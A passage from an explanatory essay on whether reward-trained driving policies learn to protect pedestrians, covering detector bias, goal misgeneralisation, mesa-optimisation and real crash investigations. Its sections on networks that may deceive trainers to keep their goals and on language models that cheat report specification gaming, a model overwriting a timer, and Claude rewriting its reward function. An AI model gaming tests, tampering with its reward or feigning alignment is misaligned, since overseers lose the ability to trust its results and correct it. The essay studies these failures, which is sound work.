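| Lighter skin | 27.3% | 47.2% |
| Darker skin | 27.2% | 44.0% |

The rows on skin tone come from a single American dataset, so they can't be compared directly with the rows on age. The evidence on skin tone is mixed. Neither average difference is statistically significant, but *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier study that found 2.8% lower precision for people with darker skin in poor light. The gap between children and adults is large and appeared with every detector.

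Li and colleagues suggest that the detectors miss children because children take up fewer pixels, which would be a limit of the observations. But children were also about 3% of the people labelled by age. If they were equally rare in the training data, learning what children look like would have improved the detectors' training performance only slightly. Comparing children with adults of the same height in pixels would help separate the two causes.

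Some of the failures are probably not the camera's fault. On the same images, a detector called PRNet missed 61% of the children and another called Faster R-CNN missed 26%. At least some of the children PRNet missed must therefore have been detectable, unless Faster R-CNN simply reports people more freely. (The study doesn't count false alarms.)

Khoshkdahan and colleagues ran a larger test of pose and obstruction, with eight detectors and nearly 195,000 pedestrians from 31 European cities. The detectors' miss rate was 21.1 percentage points higher when a joint in the lower body was hidden, 12.2 points higher for the upper body and 4.7 points higher for the head. Several joints are often hidden at once, so these figures don't isolate the effect of each one. The miss rate was also 6.8 points higher for people standing with their legs together than for people whose legs were apart or bent,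 and 6.3 points higher for people side-on to the camera than for people with their backs to it. This last difference is worrying because people crossing the road are usually side-on.

These patterns suggest that the detectors rely heavily on visible, separated legs. A policy built on such a detector might fail to brake for someone standing behind a low wall, and an observer could easily mistake the failure for indifference to pedestrians.

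### Sensing the collision

Computing the reward also takes information, but in a simulator this doesn't have to come from the car's sensors. The simulator stores the position of every object, so its program can subtract points whenever the car hits a person, even one the policy never observed. This is how the car in the earlier Q-learning example could learn to slow down for a parked van without observing anyone behind it. Majumdar and colleagues' model works the same way, with rewards that depend on the true state and actions that depend on observations.

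A program in a real car has no access to the true state, so it has to detect collisions from sensor readings. Suppose it uses sudden changes in speed. If a 1,500 kg car travelling at 10 metres per second hits a 75 kg adult and carries them along, the car slows by about 0.5 metres per second, roughly as much as it would in a tenth of a second of firm braking. If the car is travelling at 5 metres per second and hits a 20 kg child, it slows by less than 0.07 metres per second, which might be hard to distinguish from the effect of a bump in the road.

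A program could use a camera-based detector to identify what the car hit, but the detector's errors would then affect the reward. Suppose the designer sets the penalty for hitting anyone at 1,000, and the detector misses people at the average rates in Li and colleagues' study, 43.9% for children and 23.8% for adults. The average penalty would be 561 for hitting a child and 762 for hitting an adult. If braking carried a penalty of 1, the best policy would brake when the risk of hitting an adult reached 0.13%, but would not brake for a child until the risk reached 0.18%. Detection is presumably better right in front of the bumper, so the real gap might be smaller. Still, the car would learn from a reward that unintentionally penalizes hitting children less than hitting adults.

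The errors are harder to notice if the reward relies on the same camera as the policy. When that camera misses a person, the car doesn't brake and the program doesn't record a penalty, so the drive looks uneventful in the training data.

In Kendall and colleagues' experiment, the reward depended on a safety driver, who can notice things that a single camera misses. But the driver has to intervene before the car hits anyone. The reward therefore reflects the driver's prediction of a collision, and the car receives no data on whether that prediction was right.

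## Does a network trained on a reward adopt that reward as its goal?

Suppose a designer sets a large enough penalty for hitting people, writes a program that detects every collision, and fits cameras that show every pedestrian in time. Training can then produce a policy that earns nearly all the reward available in the situations it was trained on. Its behaviour in other situations depends on the goal it has learned, which might be the reward itself, the safety of people, or something else that happened to produce the same driving in training. Most of the theory and experiments on this question come from outside driving.

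### "Reward is enough"

In *Reward is enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton make the most ambitious claim for rewards. They argue that an agent in a rich environment needs many abilities to earn much reward, so training that raises its reward will tend to produce these abilities without a separate objective for each one. For example, a car that earns reward only for arriving unharmed has to perceive, remember and predict. The lecture *Reward 2022* (2022) lists this claim beside the older reward hypothesis, which holds that any goal can be described as maximising the expected total of a single number. The reward hypothesis doesn't address which abilities an agent will develop through training.

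TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) calls the newer claim so vague that it is almost meaningless, and says Silver and colleagues repeat it instead of offering specific evidence. Self-play provides some evidence, since Gigaflow's policy learned to merge from a reward with no term for merging. But the Tartu policy did not learn who should go first at a stop line, so a reward is not enough for every ability people want from a driver.

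Another objection is to using a single number as the reward. Silver and colleagues hold that one number can represent weighted combinations of objectives, trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) disputes their view that methods with several separate objectives are only for special cases. In driving, a single number creates the exchange rates between progress and harm described earlier, so some designers prefer to rank their objectives.

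Neither objection settles what goal a trained network pursues. AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021) describes the hypothesis as the claim that maximising reward may be enough to understand intelligence. That claim could be true even if every trained network used its intelligence to pursue a goal other than reward.

### Turner: reward as a cause of habits

In the earlier REINFORCE example, the return multiplied a gradient that changed the weights, but the policy never received the return as an input. Alex Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that we should therefore think of reward as something that builds decision-making habits, and shouldn't expect the agent to adopt it as a goal.

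His example is a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the action, and those computations are about rubbish and bins. Later the robot learns that pressing the button changes its behaviour. Training has never strengthened any tendency to seek the button, so this knowledge alone gives the robot no reason to press it. The robot may even have a reason not to, since it could predict that pressing the button would train it to press the button and ignore rubbish.

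Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably chooses getting the reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting the reward. A car that was a reward optimiser would disable the program that counts collisions rather than stop for a person without being rewarded. The simulated cars in the earlier studies never had that choice, because none of their actions could alter the program.

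Training selects policies that get high reward. Turner argues that this selects for wanting reward no more strongly than for wanting anything else that always accompanies it. If an agent is rewarded only for reaching a target, and the target is the only red object around, seeking red objects works as well as seeking reward. Similarly, evolution selected for passing on genes, yet it produced people who care more about food and friends than about their number of descendants.

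The AI researcher Paul Christiano makes a more serious objection in the comments. He argues that if an agent understands the world well, choosing actions it expects to be rewarded will tend to get more reward than trying to complete the task, so gradient descent will favour that policy over time. The two policies get equal reward only if the reward matches the task perfectly, which he considers an extremely strong condition.

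The faulty collision detector from the earlier example shows how this could happen. It gives an average penalty of 561 for hitting a child, so driving on at a 0.15% risk of hitting one loses 0.84 on average, while braking loses 1. Training therefore favours driving on, even though a policy that treated hitting a child as a loss of 1,000 would brake.

Christiano is right that this pressure exists, but it doesn't have to produce a network that thinks about reward. The network could just learn to brake later for small people. Training would then have copied a fault in the reward without making reward the car's goal, and the child would be no safer. Steven Byrnes, another commenter, adds that other features of training can outweigh a small difference in reward. For example, regularisation discourages some kinds of network, such as those with large weights.

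Turner later limited his argument to policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE, in which the agent doesn't plan with a model of the world. An agent that picks the action with the highest predicted reward is different, because that prediction directly determines what it does. An engineer could build such a car, for example by adding the earlier rule that scores each predicted collision at −10.

### Hubinger: networks that search for themselves

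Evan Hubinger and colleagues had raised a related possibility in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019). Gradient descent searches for weights that score well. A network that scores well on varied tasks might itself search, predicting the results of several actions and choosing the best by some internal standard. They call this mesa-optimisation. Gradient descent responds only to what the network does, so the internal standard only has to lead to the right actions during training. If everyone in the training data crossed at a crosswalk, a standard of "stop at crosswalks" would survive as easily as "avoid people".

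The theory also allows for a deceptive network, one that understands how training works and behaves well to keep its own goal from being changed. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes two hypothetical systems, one that does what its designers intended and one that pretends to because it expects them to shut it down otherwise. Both behave identically in training, so they get the same score. This would be a realistic concern only for a driving policy that knew far more about its own situation than the ones described so far.

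The theory's main weakness is that good performance doesn't show that a network contains a search or a stored objective. Gigaflow's policy switches manoeuvres when one is blocked, but it may have a separate learned response for each case. Shah and colleagues therefore define goal misgeneralisation by behaviour, without requiring the network to represent any goal. A network misgeneralises if, in new situations, it could pursue the intended goal but instead behaves as if it had a different one.

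Chris van Merwijk, a co-author of the learned-optimisation paper, says in the comments on Turner's essay that the paper had already made the essay's main point. Turner replies that the paper still treats reward as an objective, which he thinks it is not, while van Merwijk considers this a difference in terminology. Still, Hubinger and colleagues' theory suggests looking inside a car's network for one standard that it applies everywhere, while Turner's suggests looking for a collection of habits that different scenes trigger. A car with such habits might protect people well at crosswalks and badly everywhere else.

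### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrated the problem in CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles. It earns a reward of 10 for touching a coin and nothing for anything else. The team trained agents on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, always with the coin at the right-hand end.

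The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agents still got past the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The reward had been correct throughout training, but going right had always earned the same reward as going for the coin. The coin still seems to have had some influence, since the agents missed it less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have.

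Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, and more random coins reduced it further. The 100,000 levels already varied, but not in the one way that would have distinguished the two goals. Similarly, a billion kilometres of simulated driving in different towns would not teach a car to stop for jaywalkers if nobody in them jaywalked.

The team found similar results in three other tests:

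- An agent learned to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent went to the corner anyway. If the cheese varied within a small area near the corner during training, the agent still relied on location.
- Another learned to reach a yellow line. When it had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem 89% of the time, although nothing in training had favoured colour over shape.
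- A third earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. It trained with twice as many chests as keys. With twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, even though half of them were useless.

The agent came to treat keys, which are a means of opening chests, as an end. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, point out that rewards often mix means and ends, because designers include their beliefs about how to reach a goal. A reward for slowing down near crosswalks is an example. Langosco and colleagues rewarded the agent only for opening chests, so their reward did not mix the two, but the agent still confused them.

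### A wrong goal or a failed skill?

An agent that loses its way has a different problem from one that competently goes to the wrong place. Langosco and colleagues try to tell them apart by comparing two explanations of a path $\tau$. One treats the agent as pursuing some goal and averages over the possible goals. The other treats it as following a fixed rule for reacting to whatever is in front of it, and averages over the possible rules. The behaviour counts as goal-directed if

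$$p_{\text{agent}}(\tau) > p_{\text{device}}(\tau)$$

meaning that the path is more likely under the first explanation. In a simple grid world, the team simulated an agent that kept going to a goal's old location after the goal had moved. The method gave a probability of 99.99% that this was an agent with a goal. For one that had memorised a single route and moved randomly when it started elsewhere, the probability was 6.7%.

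This is close to Dennett's test, since both depend on whether attributing a goal helps to predict behaviour. But the calculation quickly becomes impractical in complicated environments, so applying it to a car on a real street would require large simplifications. Observers can still use the distinction informally. A car that stops smoothly at crosswalks but drives smoothly into a jaywalker looks like a case of goal misgeneralisation, while one that brakes, accelerates and swerves at random when it meets a jaywalker has failed in a different way.

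### Following a bad guide

In Langosco and colleagues' experiments, the agents never observed their reward, so they couldn't have detected that it had stopped. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that could, because its observations included its past reward. It had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed between episodes, and it received a reward for each correct sphere and a penalty for each wrong one. In training, it often had a partner that visited the spheres in the correct order. The agent learned to follow this partner, and to remember the order if the partner disappeared.

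Researchers then replaced the partner with one that always visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent kept following it and collected repeated penalties. It did far worse than an agent that moved at random, and worse than if it had stood still. It still avoided obstacles and kept up with the partner, so its basic skills were intact.

This is some of the best behavioural evidence that a network can learn from rewards without pursuing them. The agent had the information it needed to notice its mistake, but it kept following the bad partner. It may still have been pursuing reward, having learned too strongly that following a partner was the way to get it. It had never met a bad partner in training, so it may not have learned what a run of penalties meant. Its behaviour alone can't rule this out, but a goal of getting reward would matter little in practice if the agent didn't respond to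 the rewards it received.

The designers also trained the agent to predict where the partner was. They didn't reward it for following, but this training may have made following easier to learn.

Shah and colleagues report a related failure that depends on episode length. In another game, an agent collected apples for reward while monsters chased it, and could pick up shields for protection. It trained on episodes of 25 steps, when monsters were nearly always present. In episodes of 200 steps, it often destroyed all the monsters but kept collecting shields instead of apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes behaved correctly. The reward distinguished the two goals, since the first agent was rewarded for apples and never for shields, but its training put too little pressure on it to learn the difference.

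A language model trained without a reward made a similar mistake. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, ten worked examples of arithmetic problems, each with two unknown values that the model had to ask for. When they then asked for 6 + 2, it asked what 6 was. These cases show that goal misgeneralisation happens, but they are weak evidence of how often, because the team designed most of them to produce it.

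### Which goal did the car learn?

A driving policy could face the same ambiguity as the agent in CoinRun. Suppose that in training, an adult is always walking over each crosswalk when the car arrives, and nobody ever crosses anywhere else. "Avoid people", "avoid upright moving shapes" and "stop at crosswalks" then earn the same reward. The table shows what each goal implies in other scenes.

| Scene | Avoid people | Avoid upright moving shapes | Stop at crosswalks |
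|---|---|---|---|
| Adult walking over a crosswalk | Stops | Stops | Stops |
| Adult walking across the road elsewhere | Stops | Stops | Drives on |
| Person who has fallen in the road, away from a crosswalk | Stops | Drives on | Drives on |
| Empty crosswalk | Drives on | Drives on | Stops |
| Fallen person in one lane, upright bin rolling along the other, no time to stop | Hits the bin | Hits the person | No preference |

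The second and third scenes are enough to tell these three goals apart, if the car has one of them. There are always other possible goals, such as avoiding anything that reflects light the way clothing does. The last scene, like the earlier choice between a person and a large box, shows which goal the car prioritizes.

Including empty crosswalks in training would rule out the goal "stop at crosswalks" but not "stop at occupied crosswalks". The same ambiguity arose in inferring a reward from human driving.

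A car that drives into the fallen person may not have detected them. Engineers could check this using Shah and colleagues' definition, which counts a network as capable of a task if it can learn the task quickly compared with a network that starts from scratch. They could train the policy on a few dozen scenes with fallen people. If it soon stopped for them while an untrained network learned nothing useful from the same scenes, it probably already had most of the skill it needed and had not been using it to avoid fallen people. Testers should also vary the lighting, the car's speed and the person's position, since a single scene could give the right result by luck.

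### Training on the largest shortfalls

Adding such scenes to the training data helps, but engineers have to think of them first. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, studied a way to find them automatically. For a policy $\pi$ in a situation $\theta$, they define regret as

$$G(\pi,\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi',\theta) - V(\pi,\theta)$$

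where $V$ is the expected return. Regret is therefore how far the policy falls short of the best possible result in that situation. A second program, the adversary, looks for situations with high regret, and the policy trains on those.

Suppose a car gets a reward of 1 for driving through a scene correctly and 0 for hitting someone, and 1 scene in 1,000 has a jaywalker. A policy that stops only at crosswalks averages 0.999, so if training ends once the average is within 0.005 of the best, it could easily end with this policy. But the policy's regret in a jaywalker scene is 1, so the adversary would keep choosing those scenes, and the policy's average in training would fall to 0 until it learned to stop for jaywalkers.

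Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version of both points. If the share of revealing situations in training is no larger than the shortfall that training tolerates, a policy can pursue the wrong goal and still be within that tolerance of the best average. But if a policy's worst regret is within the tolerance of the lowest achievable, it will do nearly as well as possible in any mix of those situations after training.

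Choosing situations with high regret works better here than choosing those where the car does worst. When a child runs out too close for any car to stop, every policy gets a low return, so an adversary that minimizes return would keep choosing this scene. But the scene's regret is 0, because no policy could do better. An adversary that maximizes regret would instead choose scenes where better driving would help.

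The team tested the idea in three small games. In the first, cheese was usually in the corner of a maze, and in the second, it was usually on a dish. The third had keys and chests. They varied the share of training mazes that separated the true goal from the wrong one, testing 0%, 100% and values from 0.001% to 10%. The standard method, which picks mazes at random, needed about 10% of them to separate the two goals in the corner and keys games, and about 1% in the dish game. Since 2% was enough in CoinRun, the share needed seems to depend a lot on the task.

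With every version of regret-based training the team tried, the agent learned the right goal in the corner game when 1% of the mazes were revealing. The most advanced version, ACCEL, stores mazes with high regret and edits them to create similar ones. When the team also gave ACCEL the best possible return for each maze, the agent learned the right goal in all three games, even when only 0.001% of the original mazes were revealing.

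It worked less well when the program had to estimate the best possible return, using the highest return the agent had achieved in that maze. If the agent never finds the good solution, its estimated regret is small and the adversary moves on to other mazes. In the keys game, this version of ACCEL did worse than picking mazes at random. A car that had never stopped for a fallen person would pose the same problem, because nothing in its experience would show that stopping was possible.

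The method also needs revealing situations. When the original mazes had none, it failed unless the editing program could create them. Similarly, an adversary could not choose a driving scene with a wheelchair user if the simulator had no wheelchairs. The guarantee assumes that the reward is correct in rare situations and that the policy observes everything relevant. If the policy's observations are incomplete, the guarantee covers only the regret that some policy could have avoided with those observations, so it would not help if a person and a box looked the same to the camera.

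Regret-based training is therefore a good solution when the situations that would reveal a network's goal are too rare in ordinary training to affect what it learns. Designers still have to make those situations possible and reward the right thing in them.

### Language models that cheat

People are again arguing about whether networks pursue reward, because companies now train language models by reinforcement learning and the models sometimes cheat. In a later essay, *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, Turner points out that people use "reward hacking" for two kinds of behaviour. In specification gaming, a model finds an unintended way to do well, such as writing the expected test answers into a program instead of making the program work. In reward optimisation, it tries to raise the reward for its own sake, for example by rewriting the code that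 computes it.

Turner thinks nearly all the cheating observed so far is specification gaming. He cites an Anthropic experiment that gradually encouraged the company's model Claude to change its own reward function. By his count, Claude did so in 8 of 33,000 trials. The Tartu cars that drove round the red-light line are also an example of specification gaming, by his distinction. They avoided a penalty by driving differently, which didn't require any concept of a penalty.

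The distinction is less clear in some cases. One reader describes a model that was supposed to speed up a program but instead overwrote the timer so that it always returned 0. Another says that OpenAI's o3 sometimes does strange things that training never rewarded, as if it wanted to "solve the task", and that what it treats as the task is closer to the reward than to what people intended. Such an agent could be as unsafe as one that wanted reward.

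Turner also admits that his 2022 argument wrongly assumed that an agent forms its goals before it knows what reward is. Language models have already been trained on a lot of text about reward when reinforcement learning begins, so it could strengthen any existing reasoning about reward. He now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did, though he still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce it by itself. His original argument applies better to a driving policy trained from scratch by self-play, without any text.

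A model's written reasoning doesn't establish whether reward is its goal. A model that writes that it should do something to get a higher reward may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or repeating claims about AI systems from its training data. It might also be pursuing the reward as a means to another goal, or for its own sake. All of this evidence concerns what models do and write, and different internal goals could produce the same text.

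### Evidence from inside

Langosco and colleagues also looked at what CoinRun's value network had learned. On 950 images from different parts of the levels, its estimates were much higher near the end, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. The estimates were highest just before the end wall, but when the team made that wall passable, the agent went through it all 114 times that it reached it. This suggests that the policy and the value network had both learned the wrong thing, but not quite the same thing, since the policy was going right while the value network gave high estimates for being next to a wall.

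The two networks shared most of their layers and trained on the same reward, yet they differed in what they treated as valuable. This is another reason not to assume that Gigaflow's map of danger shows what its policy avoids.

More direct evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush et al., 2025) studied a network that had learned the game by trial and error, without being given a planning algorithm. Linear probes could read from the network's activity where it would later move and which way it would push the boxes. Changing this activity also changed the network's later moves. The network was therefore making plans and using them, which is at least part of what Hubinger and colleagues had in mind.

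The probes reveal what the network plans to do with each box, but not whether its goal is to get boxes onto marked squares or something else that always happened alongside that in training. To find out, researchers would have to separate these possible goals both in the game and inside the network.

In a car, researchers could apply the intervention described earlier to a scene where someone is walking over a crosswalk, removing the information about the crosswalk in one run and the information about the person in another. If the car fails to brake only when the crosswalk information is removed, it has learned to stop at crosswalks, even if a probe can detect the pedestrian.

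## How much do driverless cars on the road leave to learning?

Nobody outside Waymo or Tesla can run that experiment on their cars, because neither company releases its driving networks. Outsiders have to rely on what companies publish about their systems and what investigators find after crashes.

### What four companies supply

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, equips its cars with a large neural network that combines camera, lidar and radar data. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), training adjusts all parts of this network together, but the network also has to output objects, their attributes and the layout of the road. Waymo uses these outputs to check the car's plans, run simulations and compute training feedback. The network can therefore form features that nobody chose, but people still choose the categories it has to output.

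Waymo says it once relied heavily on recordings of human drivers, but its driverless cars have now covered far more miles than those recordings. A separate network, the Critic, flags poor driving in the logs, and Waymo generates better alternatives for the driving network to learn from. The driving network also learns by reinforcement learning in simulation. Knox and colleagues calculated how much progress would offset a given harm under published rewards, but nobody outside Waymo can do this for its driving network because the company doesn't list the rewards and penalties.

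Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) adds that the company tuned the Critic to catch unsafe or illegal driving as well as uncomfortable braking. Human judgements about how to drive near pedestrians could therefore still reach the network through the Critic, even if no reward term mentioned pedestrians.

The same post describes a separate layer on the car that checks every planned path against traffic laws and the limits of physics, and acts as a backstop if a path risks a collision. Waymo calls this layer "AI-based" and says it uses reinforcement learning techniques, so the learned driver isn't supervised by hand-written rules alone.

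Some of Waymo's rivals use a single "end-to-end" network that turns sensor data directly into driving. Waymo's Srikanth Thirumalai warns in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that this is risky because even the best AI models still hallucinate. He may be right, but Waymo has a commercial interest in the argument.

Tesla takes the approach he criticises. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads its AI work, argued in October 2025 that human values are very hard to write as code and easier to learn from data. One of his examples was a large puddle that a driver can either go through or avoid by briefly entering the oncoming lane. If Tesla's network learned how to weigh such choices from human driving, the values still came from people, and the network could have learned them wrongly, as networks that copy people often do. Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving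 (Supervised), or FSD, also requires a person to watch the road and take over when necessary.

Wayve, the London company that ran Kendall and colleagues' lane-following experiment, says its current system learns from driving data rather than hand-written rules. Some of its tools still use labels. For example, *GAIA-2* (2025), its network for generating driving video, can take boxes around other road users as input.

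NVIDIA, which built PilotNet, has published more about its rewards. Its *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a research model that learns from human driving and from written explanations of what caused each decision. The explanations include the reason for braking, which ordinary recordings leave out. Reinforcement learning then penalises collisions, jerky movement and departures from the human path, and rewards explanations that match the car's actions. NVIDIA says that in production cars a conventional safety system runs alongside the learned one.

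| Company | Human driving data | Labelled objects | Collision reward | Separate safety check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Yes, though driverless miles now far exceed it | Yes | Rewards and penalties, terms undisclosed | Yes, AI-based |
| Tesla | Yes | Role in training undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Wayve | Yes | In its video generator | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| NVIDIA | Yes | Yes, to compute collisions | Yes, in the research model | Yes, conventional |

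All of these entries rest on the companies' own claims, and "undisclosed" means a company does not appear to have published the details. By these accounts, all four train on human driving, so none relies on a network learning to avoid people without human examples.

### Tempe, 2018

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from a crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the car's radar had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. Fortune (2019) reports that the software first classified her as a vehicle, then reclassified her several times and failed to predict that she would cross the car's path.

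The changes mattered because, according to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the software discarded her earlier positions whenever it reclassified her. Those positions would have shown that she was moving across the road. The software then treated her either as stationary or as travelling along the neighbouring lane.

The software never classified her as a pedestrian. Even a correct classification might not have been enough, because the software was designed on the assumption that pedestrians cross only near crosswalks. The NTSB wrote that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". Uber's engineers built in this assumption by hand, but it resembles the earlier worry that a network trained only on people at crosswalks would learn to stop at crosswalks instead of for people.

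At 1.2 seconds before impact, the software identified her as a bicycle moving into the car's path, according to WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian*. It was already too late for the car to stop in time, and another rule delayed braking for one second in case the alarm was false or the human operator took over. By a rough calculation, braking immediately at 7 metres per second squared would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to under 20 mph.

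The sensors therefore worked. The classifier failed, but the car didn't need the right category, because anything crossing the road at walking pace is a reason to slow down. Most of the technical failure came from explicitly specified rules, which made the car's response depend on a category that kept changing and then delayed the braking. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road while she looked at her phone, and it also criticised Uber's safety procedures.

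### San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then drove forward about 20 feet with her underneath.

The car moved the second time because its software had inferred a side impact and tried to pull over out of traffic, according to the recall report that Cruise filed the next month with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator for vehicle safety. Pulling over would be sensible after another car had scraped its door. Cruise changed the software so that the car would stay where it was after a crash like this one.

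Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, found that one of the car's cameras had the woman's legs in view throughout. The software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them. The car therefore had some of the information it needed but failed to infer what had happened. Cruise's designers had also chosen a response that was dangerous if this inference was wrong. It is unclear how much of the inference came from a learned network, so the crash can't be blamed on learning alone.

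More reinforcement learning might not have helped, depending on how the designers set it up. In many of the training schemes described earlier, an episode ends at the first collision, so the policy gets no practice in what to do after one, however large the penalty for hitting someone. It could become very good at avoiding people without learning anything about what to do when a person is under the car.

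Cruise later admitted to sending NHTSA a false report that left out the dragging, which is a good reason to treat a company's first account of a crash with caution.

### A child outside a school

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives preliminary findings from the most recent federal investigation of a Waymo hitting a pedestrian. On 23 January 2026, in Santa Monica, California, a nine-year-old girl got out of a car in a queue near her school and quickly crossed between two stopped vehicles. An empty Waymo approaching at 17 mph in the opposite lane braked but hit her. She reported minor injuries.

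Waymo says the car had slowed to under 6 mph when it hit her, according to Santa Monica Next's *Waymo Robotaxi Strikes Child Near Santa Monica Elementary School* (2026). *NHTSA to investigate Waymo after an AV hit a child* (Wessling, 2026) reports the company's claim that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. If both figures are right, the car had less than a fifth of the kinetic energy it would have had at 14 mph, because kinetic energy is proportional to the square of speed. The NTSB's preliminary findings don't confirm either figure.

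Driving well near a school takes more than reacting quickly. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) opened an investigation into whether the car used appropriate caution, given the children, crossing guard and double-parked vehicles nearby. The speed limit where the car hit the child was 25 mph, but a 15 mph zone had ended about 40 feet earlier.

With the same braking over the same distance, a car travelling at 15 mph instead of 17 would have stopped before it reached her. Braking from 17 to 6 mph takes 253 off the square of the speed (289 − 36), and stopping from 15 mph takes less than that, 225. This assumes that Waymo's figure for the impact speed is right and that the slower car would have started braking at least as far away.

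The car could not have braked for a girl it couldn't yet detect, but it could have slowed because children were likely to be there. It was already driving well below the speed limit, but it had just turned a corner, so its speed doesn't show whether it had slowed as a precaution. Neither agency had published a final finding on the cause by early November 2026.

### Stopping for school buses

Waymo's cars have also had trouble with a rule that protects children who may be out of view. US traffic law usually requires drivers to wait for a school bus that has stopped with its red lights flashing. Waymo issued a recall in December 2025 because its cars could slow or stop for such a bus and then pass it. In Austin, Texas, one car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing.

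On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the software fix had worked, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

This resembles the Tartu policy's behaviour at stop lines. A car that only avoids collisions has a reason to stop for a bus until the road looks clear, but no reason to wait longer. That could explain why a car would stop and then drive on, but so could a failure to recognise the flashing lights, and the public record doesn't show which was the cause. If the cars already had a separate check against traffic laws, it did not prevent the violations.

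### Tesla crashes and missing details

In October 2026, a Tesla killed a 71-year-old man who was crossing Interstate 80 at night in Vallejo, California. The California Highway Patrol reviewed the car's video and found that the car had braked and swerved left before hitting him, according to UA.News' *Tesla in FSD mode fatally hits 71-year-old pedestrian in California*. The claim that Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) software was active comes from the driver, according to Dobler's (2026) *Tesla erfasst Fußgänger auf kalifornischer Autobahn tödlich, laut Fahrer war FSD aktiv*. If the software was driving, the braking and swerving suggest that it detected the man and tried to avoid him, though too late.

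Drivers' accounts of crashes can be misleading. After a Tesla killed a woman in her home in Katy, Texas, in June 2026, its driver told police that the self-driving software was on. Investigators found that he had overridden it by pressing the accelerator all the way down (Condon, 2026, *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash*).

A broader NHTSA investigation covers about 3.2 million Teslas. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* reports that the agency moved it to a more advanced stage in March 2026, after nine crashes, one fatal. Investigators are examining whether FSD detects when glare or dust has reduced its cameras' visibility and then warns the driver.

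One of the crashes behind the investigation killed Johna Story in Arizona in November 2023, according to IT之家's *特斯拉就首例FSD行人致命事故达成和解，NHTSA调查持续深入* (2026). She had got out to direct traffic after an earlier crash in sun glare. Chen reports in *Tesla settles lawsuit over fatal pedestrian crash involving Full Self-Driving* (2026) that in June 2026 Tesla settled a lawsuit over her death.

Glare makes it harder for a car to detect what is ahead, but a car that keeps its speed in glare is also failing to adjust to poor visibility. It could slow down even when its sensors can't show whether anyone is ahead, provided that its designers require this or its training rewards it. NHTSA is still deciding how far Tesla's software fell short.

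Outsiders have a hard time investigating further. Tesla redacted the description of events and the software version from federal reports on two other fatal crashes of its cars, according to TechRadar's *Tesla telemetry reportedly reveals that Autopilot was active during two fatal crashes*. Without such details, nobody can divide the blame between sensing, learning and specification, as the NTSB's reports make possible for the Tempe crash.

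### Seven injury crashes in 271 million miles

Waymo publishes the most detailed injury figures. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo counts seven crashes that injured a pedestrian, 93% fewer than the 93 expected for human drivers over the same distance.

Waymo compares its cars with all human drivers of passenger vehicles in the same areas, including drunk and distracted drivers. It adjusts for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and excludes freeways. It counts crashes regardless of who was at fault. Waymo did the analysis itself, but it used methods from peer-reviewed papers and published the data so that others can repeat the calculation.

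Waymo raises its crash figure for human drivers to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that go unreported to police. Without this adjustment, the expected number of pedestrian crashes would fall from 93 to about 63, and the reduction would still be about 89%. Chance doesn't explain the difference. If the human figure of 93 is right, a 95% confidence interval around Waymo's seven crashes puts the reduction between roughly 84% and 97%.

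It would be harder to claim that Waymo's cars are this much safer than a sober, attentive driver, because nobody has good data on how far such drivers travel. Analysts also note that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). Waymo says its cars have not driven enough miles for a meaningful comparison of deaths. Tesla publishes collision rates for supervised driving, but apparently no comparable figure for pedestrian injuries.

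### Why the crash rate doesn't reveal the goal

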